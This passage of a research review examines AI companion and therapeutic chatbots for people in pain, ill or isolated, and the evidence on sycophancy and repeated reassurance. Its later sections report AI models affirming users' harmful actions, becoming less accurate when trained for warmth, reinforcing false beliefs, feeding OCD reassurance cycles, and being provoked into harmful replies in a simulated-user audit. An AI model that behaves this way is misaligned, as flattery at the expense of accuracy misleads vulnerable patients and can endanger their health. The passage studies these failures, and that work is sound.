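Worse pain could produce much of this pattern by making partners more attentive. Pow and colleagues found that each extra point of morning pain predicted 0.13 points more solicitous support later in the day, as reported by patients. Partners may even react before the patient complains. In research described in *Pain*, an article on the evolution of pain behaviour, couples did household tasks together, and spouses' solicitous acts came both before and after visible signs of pain. A wife who has watched her husband get up stiffly for years may know he will have a bad day before he says anything.

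The longer studies don't show a consistent effect either. Birkinshaw and colleagues found four such studies of solicitous partners, covering 511 couples, and most of the analyses in those studies showed no significant link with later pain or disability. Birkinshaw and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

The same act can also mean different things to different couples. When one spouse takes over the shopping, the other may feel loved or may feel useless. The back pain study linked solicitousness to disability among people with few depressive symptoms, whereas earlier research found the link among people with many depressive symptoms. *Pain* reports that more solicitous spouses tend to be less distressed and happier in their marriages. None of these differences applies directly to a chatbot, which has no shared history with the user and does no housework.

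Studies have linked partners' coldness and hostility to more pain, which is some evidence against the idea that sympathy encourages illness. In household observations, spouses' aggression did seem to suppress visible pain behaviour, but people can hide pain without having less of it. In the arthritis study, patients' pain had increased by the evening on days when they reported more criticism or avoidance from their partners in the morning. Pow and colleagues cite another diary study, of people with chronic back pain, in which a spouse's hostility predicted more pain over the next three hours. In a ten-year study of 3,495 people included by Birkinshaw and colleagues, strain in the relationship predicted the onset of chronic pain.

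Disbelief could even make people less active. A woman whose family doubts her pain may worry that if they see her singing one day, they won't believe she's in pain the next. If a chatbot doubted her too, she would have nobody she could safely tell about a good day.

The operant argument is therefore a poor reason to withhold sympathy. It is a better reason for a chatbot not to recommend rest automatically or take over tasks the person can still do, although the evidence for even that is weak.

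### When encouraging activity can do harm

Advice to stay active is unsafe for some people, most clearly those with myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). Its central feature is post-exertional malaise, in which symptoms get worse after physical or mental effort that a healthy person would barely notice. The worsening often starts hours or a day or two later and can last for days or weeks. For example, an hour with a visitor on Monday might seem to go well but leave someone unable to sit up on Wednesday.

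For a person with ME/CFS, staying within a limit may be a skill learned from bad experiences. Researchers disagree about how well CBT works for this illness. In *Significant other behavioural responses and patient chronic fatigue syndrome symptom fluctuations*, patients who felt they received more solicitous responses reported less disability at that moment, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A chatbot should ask what happened in the days after the last visit before it suggests another. It should also take a delayed crash seriously in someone who has no diagnosis.

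Cancer pain is another exception. The Cochrane review excluded it, so the review's estimates don't apply. New or worsening pain in someone with cancer can mean that the disease has spread to a bone, which may break under ordinary loads. That person needs to contact their medical team before anyone encourages them to go for a walk.

A new injury also calls for caution, because at first pain may signal a real threat and protecting the injured part makes sense. But people with chronic pain get injured too. Someone who has had a bad back for ten years can still fall and fracture a vertebra, and a chatbot that remembers their history might mistake the new pain for another flare-up.

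Migraine is harder to classify. *Targeting individual pain catastrophizing to reduce migraine-related disability* notes that avoiding triggers can help some people and disable others. Skipping red wine is a minor change, but avoiding every bright or noisy room could end a person's social life.

### A flare-up on the day of a visit

Suppose a man with long-standing back pain is on the second day of a flare-up. His friend Joan is due to visit at three o'clock. He tells a chatbot that he can't face the visit and is going to ask her not to come.

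If a man in pain is expecting a visit from his friend Joan, an overprotective chatbot might tell him, "You poor thing, that sounds unbearable. You mustn't risk making it worse. Stay in bed and I'll write to Joan for you. Then we can have a quiet afternoon together." The first sentence is sympathetic, but he didn't say the pain was unbearable. The second treats the visit as a physical danger without evidence. The third recommends rest and takes over a message he could write himself. The last rewards him for cancelling by offering the chatbot's company in place of Joan's.

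A dismissive companion might reply, "It's only a flare-up, and you've had plenty of those. Lots of people with bad backs still see their friends. Get dressed and you'll soon forget about it." The first sentence may be true, but "only" belittles the pain. The second implies that he is weaker than other people, which he may already have heard from his family. The third promises relief, but he may still be in pain at four o'clock. The reply also includes no question that might reveal whether he fell yesterday.

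The following reply accepts that he is in pain and still tries to keep some of the visit.

| Line | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "Two days of this, and now it's Joan's day too. That's miserable." | It acknowledges the pain and the disappointment without making either sound dangerous. |
| "Is this your usual kind of flare-up, or is anything different?" | It checks for a new problem before encouraging activity. New weakness or numbness in the legs, or trouble passing urine, would need urgent medical help. |
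| "If it's the usual, could she come for twenty minutes while you lie on the sofa?" | It offers a smaller visit, so that he doesn't have to choose between a full afternoon and nothing. |
| "She could make the tea." | It suggests help that makes the visit possible. Help that replaced the visit would be a solicitous response. |
| "If that's still too much, what other day would you offer her?" | It leaves the decision to him and makes it less likely that one cancellation becomes several. |

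The chatbot shouldn't send all five lines at once. Hunter and colleagues found that people in a flare-up were often unable to engage with their pain app, and that they valued features that demanded little of them. The first two lines are enough at first, and he can answer them in a couple of words. An explanation of how chronic pain works can wait until he is in less pain.

If he still wants to cancel, the chatbot should accept it and stay just as friendly, since he has information about his back that it lacks. He can write to Joan himself, perhaps suggesting Thursday, and the chatbot can ask that day how she was before asking about his back. If she comes and he is much worse for the next two days, he has reason to plan a shorter visit and, if it keeps happening, to talk to a doctor. With someone who already knows they have ME/CFS, the chatbot should from the start treat cancelling as a reasonable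 way to stay within their limits, and look for contact that takes less energy, such as a short voice message from Joan.

### What nobody has tested in a chatbot

Researchers have not compared these three replies in an AI system, so the case for the last one rests on studies of partners and therapists. Nobody has shown that a solicitous chatbot makes people in pain less active, or that supportive replies from a chatbot make up for relatives' doubts about the pain. Researchers also don't know whether people in a flare-up follow a chatbot's suggestion to make a shorter visit, or whether a chatbot can detect a new injury or post-exertional malaise from what they type.

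The nearest evidence comes from digital treatments rather than companions. *Effects of Digital Health Interventions in Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain* combined 88 studies of pain intensity and found that 6 of 12 kinds of digital treatment, including some apps, reduced pain more than the control condition, though the certainty of the evidence was low or very low. In *Virtual Coach–Guided Online Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Chronic Pain*, a small pilot trial, people guided by a virtual coach became more engaged in activities, while those on a waiting list did not. In *A Therapeutic Conversational Agent (Solace) for Management of Chronic Pain* (Slepian, Buryk-Iggers and colleagues, 2026), fear of movement fell after a single session with the chatbot, but the study had no control group.

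A direct test would give people with chronic pain the same companion chatbot and randomly vary only how it responds to flare-ups. Over three months, researchers could count the visits people kept and the steps they took, and record pain interference and any delayed worsening after activity. If one style of reply reduced disability more than another by an effect size of 0.12, which is CBT's advantage over active controls, the trial would need about 1,100 people in each group. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which divides 16 by the square of the expected effect size (16 ÷ 0.12²).

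## What happens when patients use support chatbots

No trial has yet varied how a companion chatbot responds to flare-ups, but researchers have begun giving chatbots to people who are ill, in care, or old and living alone. Most studies asked whether people liked the chatbot, and fewer measured whether they became less lonely. The products also have different purposes, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the others. Solace and Therabot are therapeutic chatbots, while the talking robots and speakers that some older people keep at home are companions. Cancer patients often use general assistants such as ChatGPT, mainly for information but sometimes for comfort.

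### Half an hour with Solace

Solace is a therapeutic chatbot for adults with chronic pain, made by the company ManagingLife. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy and acceptance and commitment therapy, and it divides the work of a session among several language models:

1. The user types a message or picks a suggested opening.
2. A coordinating program passes the message to one of several agents, each set up for one part of a therapy session. One agent, for example, handles the move from one stage of the session to the next.
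3. That agent drafts a reply, usually one to four sentences long.
4. A separate checker tests the draft for safety.
5. If the draft passes, the user sees it. If it fails, the system discards it and another agent writes a replacement.

Solace also screens for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, a medical emergency or a request for advice on prescription drugs. When it detects one, it gives a prepared reply that directs the person to professional help and discourages further discussion of the subject. These safeguards suit dangers that show up in a single message, but they could miss a chatbot that approved of every cancelled visit, because no single reply would look unsafe.

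Slepian and colleagues recruited people with chronic pain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 221 people who filled in the first questionnaires, 184 started a conversation with the chatbot, Solace, and 175 stayed for at least 25 minutes. Sessions lasted 39 minutes on average, with 29 messages from the participant. Participants rated Solace's usability at 85 out of 100, which counts as excellent.

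They also reported a strong therapeutic alliance, meaning they felt that they and Solace agreed on goals and tasks and had some kind of bond. The bond was the weakest of the three parts, but participants still gave a median rating of 5, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), for believing that Solace was genuinely concerned for their welfare. People can evidently come to feel cared for within one session, even by software they know is an experimental pain tool.

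Several scores improved slightly between the start and end of the study. The last column shows each change divided by the score's standard deviation at the start.

| Measure | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain resilience | 28.1 | 30.6 | +0.24 |
| Fear of movement | 43.4 | 41.8 | −0.23 |
| Engagement in activities | 31.7 | 33.0 | +0.16 |
| Anxiety | 10.5 | 10.0 | −0.12 |
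| Pain interference | 11.6 | 11.2 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to have pain | 30.0 | 29.5 | −0.06 |
| Social functioning | 13.0 | 13.1 | +0.02 |

Chance alone could explain the last two changes. In one passage, Slepian and colleagues list willingness to have pain among the improvements, but their figures show that engagement in activities improved instead.

### Why these scores don't show that Solace works

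Participants answered questions about anxiety and pain interference over the past seven days twice, roughly an hour apart, so both answers described almost the same week. A conversation can't change how much pain interfered with the days before it. The lower scores must reflect something else, such as a better mood, a more positive view of the week or a wish to please the researchers.

A control group would help separate these possibilities. If other people with chronic pain had spent half an hour reading a leaflet or talking to a general assistant, and their scores had improved just as much, there would be no reason to credit Solace's pain psychology in particular. Researchers would also have to follow both groups for weeks to learn whether anyone became more active.

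The sample is also a problem, because participants averaged 43 years old and more than half worked full-time. Each received £18, and the software showed anyone who tried to leave early how much time remained. Nearly everyone stayed, but under these conditions that doesn't show that a patient would come back unpaid on a bad night. Slepian and colleagues note that digital pain programmes often have high dropout rates.

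The study also didn't test whether the safeguards would work when needed. According to its abstract, they "performed appropriately", but no participant wrote anything that should have triggered them. Medication came up in 89 conversations and death in two, but nobody asked for a drug recommendation or expressed suicidal thoughts.

The evidence is stronger for Therabot, a therapeutic chatbot that also uses generative AI. Slepian and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which its users had clinically significant improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorder risk after four and eight weeks, compared with people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, but no trial has yet compared Solace with even that.

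Even if Therabot works as well as the trial suggests, the result applies only to a structured treatment for particular symptoms. It doesn't show that a companion app relieves loneliness, or that Therabot would help somebody whose low mood comes from years of back pain. Solace needs a similar trial, preferably one that compares it with an alternative activity.

### The same chatbot can seem comforting and cold

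Hunter and colleagues interviewed nine people who had used the pain app Curable for 12 weeks, far longer than anyone spent with Solace. The participants were aged 35 to 70 and had lived with back pain for at least three years. A chatbot called Clara guides users through the app's audio lessons, articles and exercises.

In interviews, some participants described the chatbot Clara as a companion that wouldn't judge them and made few social demands. The researchers concluded that such a chatbot could reduce shame, guilt and loneliness in people who find company draining or fear being judged. Other participants missed facial expressions and real warmth, and one called Clara robotic and cold.

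The reports of comfort came from interviews with five people, and the reports of coldness came from three of those same five. A person can apparently find a chatbot easier to face than a stranger and still feel that something is missing. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by sorting patients into those who like chatbots and those who don't.

The evidence that Clara made anyone less lonely is weak, because the study didn't measure loneliness. The interviewer presented each theory to the participants and asked them to confirm, reject or refine it, so the idea that a chatbot might ease isolation came from the researchers. One participant's supporting comment was hypothetical. They said that meeting someone after long isolation can be intimidating, so something "not quite real" would be easier.

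Participants were more definite about what could go wrong. Some had used other apps that repeatedly asked them to record their symptoms, and one found that this made the pain worse by keeping attention on it. A companion that opens every conversation by asking for a pain score could have the same effect. Several participants objected to the idea of getting an app instead of a follow-up appointment, which could feel like being abandoned. Patients could feel this way if a clinic recommends a chatbot while discharging them.

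### Cancer patients and general assistants

People with cancer often use a general-purpose AI assistant while they wait to see a doctor. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at a hospital in Antalya, Turkey, who had been diagnosed within the past six months. Most used ChatGPT, and 60% said they had used AI more since their diagnosis.

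One woman found a lump in her breast in the evening and asked ChatGPT what the good and bad possibilities were and which department she should go to. Another uploaded her biopsy report because she didn't understand the terms, learned from the reply that she had cancer, and then made a doctor's appointment. The chatbot was useful to both women because it was available before a doctor was, but the second woman received life-changing news from software whose answer was based only on her report. Alemdar and colleagues cite an analysis of 56 cancer studies in which chatbots' answers were accurate 76% of the time on average, and their diagnoses 67%.

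Participants said that chatbots gave them temporary relief and that lasting reassurance came mainly from their doctor's explanation. Some compared the chatbot's answers with their doctor's. Others didn't tell their doctors they used a chatbot, because they feared being judged.

The interview setting may have strengthened the first of these findings, because the interviewer was an oncologist who was treating some of the participants. Patients may hesitate to tell their own doctor that a chatbot comforted them more. The researchers tried to reduce this effect by inviting criticism and having other people analyse the transcripts. The finding is still plausible, since a doctor can examine the patient, order another scan and take responsibility for a plan.

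All 20 participants had chosen to use a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbot users coped better or worse than other patients. It also doesn't show how a chatbot affects someone who talks to it every night during months of chemotherapy, because most participants described looking for information rather than company.

Alemdar and colleagues write that research on chatbots in cancer care has concentrated on whether their answers are accurate and readable, with only a few studies interviewing patients. A review, *Empathic AI for Patient-Centered Cancer Care*, found that 40 of 44 studies referred to emotional support for patients or caregivers. This shows strong interest in using AI for comfort, but a study can mention emotional support without testing whether patients felt better.

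### Speakers and robots for older people living alone

Researchers have measured loneliness much more often in older people. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, summarised 32 studies of technology for people aged 60 and over. Several of them tested devices or chatbots with people who lived alone, including these four:

| Technology | People | Comparison | Result |
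|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant routines, 12 weeks | 50 people with chronic muscle or joint pain | Another version of the routines | Loneliness fell significantly in the group with enhanced routines |
| AI care robot, two months | 60 people | A control group | Loneliness and isolation improved more with the robot |
| AI smart speaker, two months | 291 people | Less frequent users | Frequent users became less lonely |
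| Chatbot for preventing dementia, eight weeks | 110 people | Users who felt less of a social presence | Feeling more of a presence had no significant effect on isolation |

The first study comes closest to the situation of a lonely person in pain. Its participants talked to a voice assistant twice a day, and one group used enhanced routines. Depression scores fell in both groups, but the study had no group without an assistant, so we can't tell whether the assistant caused the fall. Loneliness fell significantly only in the group with enhanced routines. That doesn't prove the enhanced routines worked better, because loneliness in the other group might have fallen by nearly as much.

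The robot study has a better comparison, although it had only 30 people in each group. The smart speaker result is weaker because people chose how much to use the device, and those whose mood was already improving might have chatted more. In interviews, participants in the robot study said that the robot restored their routine as well as keeping them company.

A larger group of studies also gives mixed results. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* reviewed nine studies. Six found significant reductions in loneliness, particularly those that used social robots, and the other three found no significant effect.

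### A robot with people behind it

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) is one of the more careful trials, but the small talking robot it tested, BOCCO emo, only looked like an AI companion. Murayama and Takase randomly assigned 73 lonely people living alone in and around Tokyo to receive the robot for four weeks, or to receive nothing until the study was over. The 68 who completed the trial averaged 82 years old, and 94% were women.

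Participants spoke to the robot about their day or their worries. Trained human operators listened to the messages and wrote sympathetic replies, which the robot then read aloud. Operators worked in shifts, so somebody could answer at any hour. The robot could also relay messages from relatives, and it gave automatic quizzes and reminders about meals and medicines.

In Murayama and Takase's trial, loneliness scores fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group, on a scale from 20 to 80. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) is less than half the 7 points they had considered meaningful when planning the trial. If the scale's standard deviation is 10, as they also assumed at that stage, the effect size is about 0.31, which matches the average that Lasgaard and colleagues found for one-to-one programmes between people.

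The match with human programmes makes sense because the robot's operators were providing human attention. Replacing them with a language model would be cheaper but might remove what helped. In the student trial described earlier, a fellow student reduced loneliness but a supportive chatbot did not.

Participants wrote that BOCCO emo had encouraged them to talk to other people more, but the trial found no significant difference between the groups in how often they saw or phoned friends and relatives. The robot seems to have eased loneliness without measurably increasing such contact, at least within a month.

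The trial also excluded people with physical or cognitive impairments, so its results are a poor guide to how someone who can't get out of bed would respond.

Evidence on robots without human operators in care homes is mixed. Murayama and Takase cite trials in which AIBO, a robotic dog, and Paro, a robotic seal, reduced loneliness, while the humanoid robot Pepper had no significant effect. AIBO and Paro resemble pets, so fluent speech may not be essential for reducing loneliness. Zhang and Qin describe a test in which researchers gave a companion robot a newer language model. The robot answered faster and users found its conversation more natural, but their ratings of its companionship changed little.

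Zhang and Qin also looked for studies of generative AI and loneliness in people returning home from hospital, but found none that followed patients through that change. This gap is important because a patient may lose the company of nurses and visitors in the same week they find they can no longer manage the stairs.

### People with dementia

A chatbot seems well suited to someone who repeats the same story, because it doesn't get bored. In *MindTalker*, Xygkou, Ang and colleagues (2024) tested a voice app of the same name with eight people aged 59 to 81. Seven had early-stage dementia, and one had memory problems but no diagnosis. Dementia therapists helped design the app, which runs on GPT-4 and talks with users about their own photographs.

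One woman liked being able to talk to the chatbot about her sons again without hearing "You've already told me that." Another was pleased when it remembered her husband's name and asked how he was. Others found the chatbot one-sided and repetitive. One woman had uploaded pictures of her dogs and expected it to comment, for example by saying whether it liked puppies, but it only asked more questions.

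The study lasted about a month, but five of the eight participants used MindTalker for less than an hour in total. The woman who enjoyed hearing her husband's name used it for four and a half hours, more than a third of the group's time. She may have used it more because she liked it, or she may have come to like it as it learned more about her. Xygkou and colleagues reported only the interviews and left the questionnaire results for another paper, so the study gives no figure for loneliness.

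One therapist warned that people with dementia often answer "no" to a demanding question but will respond to a short, gentle instruction. "Tell me about this dog" might therefore work better than "What do you remember about that day?" An open question that helps someone with back pain explain a bad week could be too demanding for someone with dementia.

Voice apps also have trouble understanding some of these users. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* (Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a speech recognition program made errors on about 21% of words from people with dementia, compared with about 8% from people without cognitive problems. One man in the MindTalker study was angry at first because he felt the app wasn't listening, an impression that recognition errors could produce.

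Larger studies have mostly tested robots. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026), in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, reviewed 40 studies of people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment and their caregivers. Only eight were randomised, and 24 tested robots. The studies rarely measured loneliness. The review found no trial comparing a system based on a large language model with usual care that was large enough to give a reliable answer.

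In one of the randomised trials, which included 103 nursing-home residents, one group had a companion robot called Kabochan until researchers took it away. By week 16, the residents' symptoms were causing their caregivers less distress. After the robot was removed, symptoms such as agitation became more severe in the group that had had it. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the robot had been helping, but losing it could also have upset the residents. Symptoms worse than at the start of the trial would suggest that the removal itself did harm, rather than only ending a benefit. No other health outcome differed significantly between the groups.

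In a test with 80 people, an automated telephone service improved memory and reduced depression scores. The result is promising for people who can't manage an app, but it comes from a single study.

In one small study of long-term care residents, the average session with a conversational system grew from under three minutes to almost 54 after researchers upgraded it to GPT-3.5. Six of the ten participants wanted to talk to it again. Chan and colleagues caution that longer conversations show engagement, not better health. Still, an enjoyable 54-minute conversation may be worthwhile for a resident who would otherwise sit alone, provided it doesn't replace a visit or a walk.

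### What patients valued and what researchers measured

Patients with very different illnesses valued some of the same things, but researchers measured different outcomes in each group.

| Group | What people valued | What they disliked or feared | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic pain | Ease of use, no judgement | Coldness, constant symptom tracking, an app in place of care | Usability, alliance, fear of movement and pain interference |
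| New cancer diagnosis | Quick explanations before an appointment | Relief that soon faded, being judged for using AI | Experiences, through interviews |
| Older people living alone | Company, reminders and routine | Slow replies, loss of privacy, less human contact | Loneliness, isolation and depression |
| Dementia | Patience with repeated stories, remembered names | Repetitive questions, feeling unheard | Memory, symptoms, caregiver distress and length of use |

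Availability mattered most when something happened outside office hours, as when one woman found a lump in the evening. BOCCO emo also had operators on duty around the clock. Round-the-clock support is clearly useful to a housebound person whose pain is worst at night, whether or not it makes them less lonely over time.

People also valued company that didn't seem to burden anyone. The woman who talked about her sons didn't have to worry about boring her listener, and someone who finds visitors exhausting can stop talking to Clara without causing offence. Earlier research found that some people in pain withdraw from friends to avoid burdening them. Such company could matter a great deal to them, but it could also make withdrawing easier. None of these studies followed users long enough to show whether a chatbot gives people a rest between visits or gradually replaces the visits.

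The harms in the table are mostly disappointments, which may partly reflect who took part. Interviews with current users leave out people who quit in distress, and a one-hour study is too short to detect dependence. The Tokyo trial compared how often people saw friends and family, but most of the other studies reported no such measure. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that companions are safe for patients.

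Evidence is thinnest for the people who might rely on a companion most. Slepian and colleagues knew of no earlier study of a fully generative chatbot for treating chronic pain, and their own had no control group. That leaves no randomised trial of a generative AI companion in people with chronic pain. The cancer interviews can't substitute for such a trial in people undergoing treatment. None of these studies set out to recruit people with physical disabilities, and the Tokyo trial excluded them.

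Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. Researchers could recruit people through home nursing services, lend half of them a companion chatbot for three months and offer the rest a weekly phone call from a volunteer. They could then measure loneliness on days when participants did not use the chatbot, count visits and missed appointments, and ask those who stopped using it why.

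## Agreement and repeated reassurance

A woman in Antalya got a useful answer when she asked ChatGPT about a lump, but someone who asks about the same lump eight times in an evening is probably looking for reassurance, and a chatbot that keeps answering may make them more anxious. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Agreement and repeated reassurance can both feel kind at the time, but they are riskier for a person who is ill and has nobody else to ask.

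### Agreement, warmth, validation and tact

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own good. Early tests measured agreement with false statements, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it has contradicted the user's words and told them what they hoped to hear.

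Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his blood thinner because it covered his arms in bruises, and asks whether that was sensible. Replying "You know your own body best" would be sycophantic. "Bruises like that would put anyone off" validates his experience without approving of what he did. Tact is a way of telling him what he may not want to hear: "I can see why you stopped, but it could put you at risk of a clot. Could you ring your doctor or pharmacist today?"

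Warmth is a matter of tone. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's replies lead people to infer good intentions. All three replies to the man are warm, but only the first could contribute to a stroke.

### Why training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy can come from training a chatbot to give the replies people prefer, as described earlier. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that replies matching a user's stated view often earn higher ratings, and that training on those ratings can make a chatbot less truthful. Even a slight preference for agreement can therefore make a chatbot more agreeable in general, including when users are wrong.

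Sycophancy probably does more harm to people who are ill. Their symptoms are often ambiguous, so a comforting interpretation is hard to disprove. Someone whose exercises hurt or whose tablets cause nausea may be hoping for permission to stop. A housebound person may go days without meeting anybody who would question their thinking. However, the main experiments on sycophancy did not set out to recruit patients.

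### What agreement does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

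The second figure, 47%, counts only replies that took a clear position. The median model took one on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it clearly endorsed about 670 of them, or roughly one in ten. In the Reddit test, the models had to give a verdict with no explanation, which is not how a companion would normally reply.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults, reported in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The team instructed one version of the chatbot, GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

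| Outcome, agreeing chatbot compared with disagreeing one | Real conflict | Imagined disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (7-point scale) | +1.04 | +2.04 and +1.53 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right (7-point scale) | −0.49 | −1.45 and −1.03 |

People also rated the agreeing chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more, and in the live chat were 13% more inclined to use it again. Neither a friendlier style nor believing that a person had written the reply made a difference to their judgement of the dispute. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect. A woman in pain who thinks her sister no longer believes her could easily have this kind of conversation every week.

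The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the gap came from one chatbot agreeing with people and how much from the other telling them they had behaved badly. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. This complicates companion design, because a chatbot that only listens may seem to be taking the user's side.

The word "dependence" in the title also overstates the data, which show only that people said they would use the chatbot again. The study did not measure whether they felt distressed without it or found it hard to stop. It measured all outcomes immediately after one conversation, so it is unknown whether anyone actually failed to apologise.

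The evidence about patients is much weaker. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes an analysis of thousands of psychiatric records that found instances of chatbots reinforcing false beliefs or worsening eating disorders. These cases show that harm is possible, but not how common it is. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes that a long conversation can become a "single-person echo chamber", in which the chatbot repeats users' own interpretations in more persuasive form, though it acknowledges that many aspects of this proposal are speculative.

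### Does training for warmth make a chatbot less accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations between people and chatbots, had a model rewrite the chatbot's side in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on the result. They compared each model with its original version on questions with checkable answers. On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often, and 8.6 points more often on medical questions. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than these averages.

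The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness with their question, and was 12.1 points when they expressed both an emotion and a mistaken belief. An unhappy patient with a wrong idea about a symptom would express both.

To check whether training itself was the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the original models or better.

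Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three models on nearly 16,000 conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Accuracy on questions from medical exams fell about equally either way:

| Model | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
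|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3 | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models got worse because the training conversations were unlike the test questions. Their controls seem to contradict those of Ibrahim and colleagues, but Ibrahim's team used larger models, which may degrade less when trained on new material.

Shi and colleagues' own data still give some reason to worry about warmth. They trained three models on a second dataset that resembled the tests, using either warm replies throughout or a tone suited to each task, such as a firm one when the user was seeking agreement. Uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of honesty under pressure. With the varied tone, one model's score rose by 20 points and the other two fell by 6 and 8. The test had only 125 questions, so the exact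 size of these changes is uncertain.

A companion AI can probably be both warm and accurate, but not if its developer simply trains it to be warm about everything. It could respond gently to a user who had a bad night and still give them plain facts about their blood thinner.

### How reassurance keeps a worry going

Health anxiety is persistent, distressing worry about illness, usually based on misreading ordinary bodily sensations. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), unwanted thoughts cause distress, and the person repeats certain acts to relieve it, which can include asking for reassurance.

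The cycle has four stages: worry, asking, relief and renewed doubt. A woman has a headache and thinks of a brain tumour. She asks her husband whether it could be one, and feels better when he says no. An hour later she wonders whether he would have said the same if she had told him the pain was only on the left, so she asks again. She has learned from the relief that asking works, but it came before she could find out what would have happened if she had waited.

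*A Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Chatbot (Otis) for Health Anxiety Management* explains that reassurance maintains anxiety because people miss the chance to discover that they can cope with the fear. Exposure and response prevention, the main psychological treatment for OCD, deliberately gives patients that chance. They face what they fear without doing what would relieve the fear, until what they predicted doesn't happen or they find they can bear not knowing.

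People seek reassurance to settle a doubt, and support to help them live with it. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed 20 people with OCD or health anxiety and found that those with health anxiety did not report seeking support. A chatbot that offers company in place of an answer may therefore disappoint people with health anxiety at first.

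### Could a tireless chatbot make this worse?

*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) argues that it could. Relatives hesitate, get tired and eventually refuse to answer, whereas a chatbot replies at once and sounds confident, and the user can rephrase the question until the answer fits the fear exactly. The chatbot may also respond as if the danger were as great as the user fears. If someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, an agreeable model might list remote possibilities when a plain "no" would be more accurate.

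When relatives repeatedly answer the same question, OCD symptoms often get worse and treatment tends to work less well. Zaboski and colleagues extend that finding to chatbots by analogy, but they say that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with what patients learn in treatment.

Research on web searching gives the analogy some support. Cyberchondria is repeated online searching for health information that makes a person more anxious and is hard to stop. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a pooled correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. But *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*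 says direct evidence that generative AI causes cyberchondria is still lacking. In a Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, people who trusted AI more reported a smaller increase in anxiety. Trusting the answers may have calmed them, or people frightened by the answers may have stopped trusting AI.

The most direct evidence is *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026), an analysis of 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI for a compulsion, mainly to seek reassurance, confess or get help with decisions. One person now asked ChatGPT the questions they used to ask friends, and suspected that the friends took their silence for recovery. Another said that ChatGPT goes into specifics that Google doesn't, and that it was very hard to stop. A few people said using AI helped. Barkhuff found the posts by searching for "AI" and "ChatGPT"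 and coded them alone, so the study shows that people use AI this way, but not how often or whether it made anyone's OCD worse.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play users with different vulnerabilities and try to provoke nine chatbots into harmful replies. Another model scored the 810 conversations. The chatbots behaved least worryingly with simulated users who had OCD, and with those who mainly wanted reassurance or quick relief. However, each conversation had at most ten exchanges, which is too short to show the harm a reassurance cycle does over weeks, through replies that may each be sensible.

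### Going over the same problem together

Co-rumination is when people repeatedly talk over a problem together. Two friends might spend every phone call discussing one friend's awful boss, going back over what the boss said and how it felt without deciding anything. This differs from reassurance-seeking because neither friend is trying to settle a doubt.

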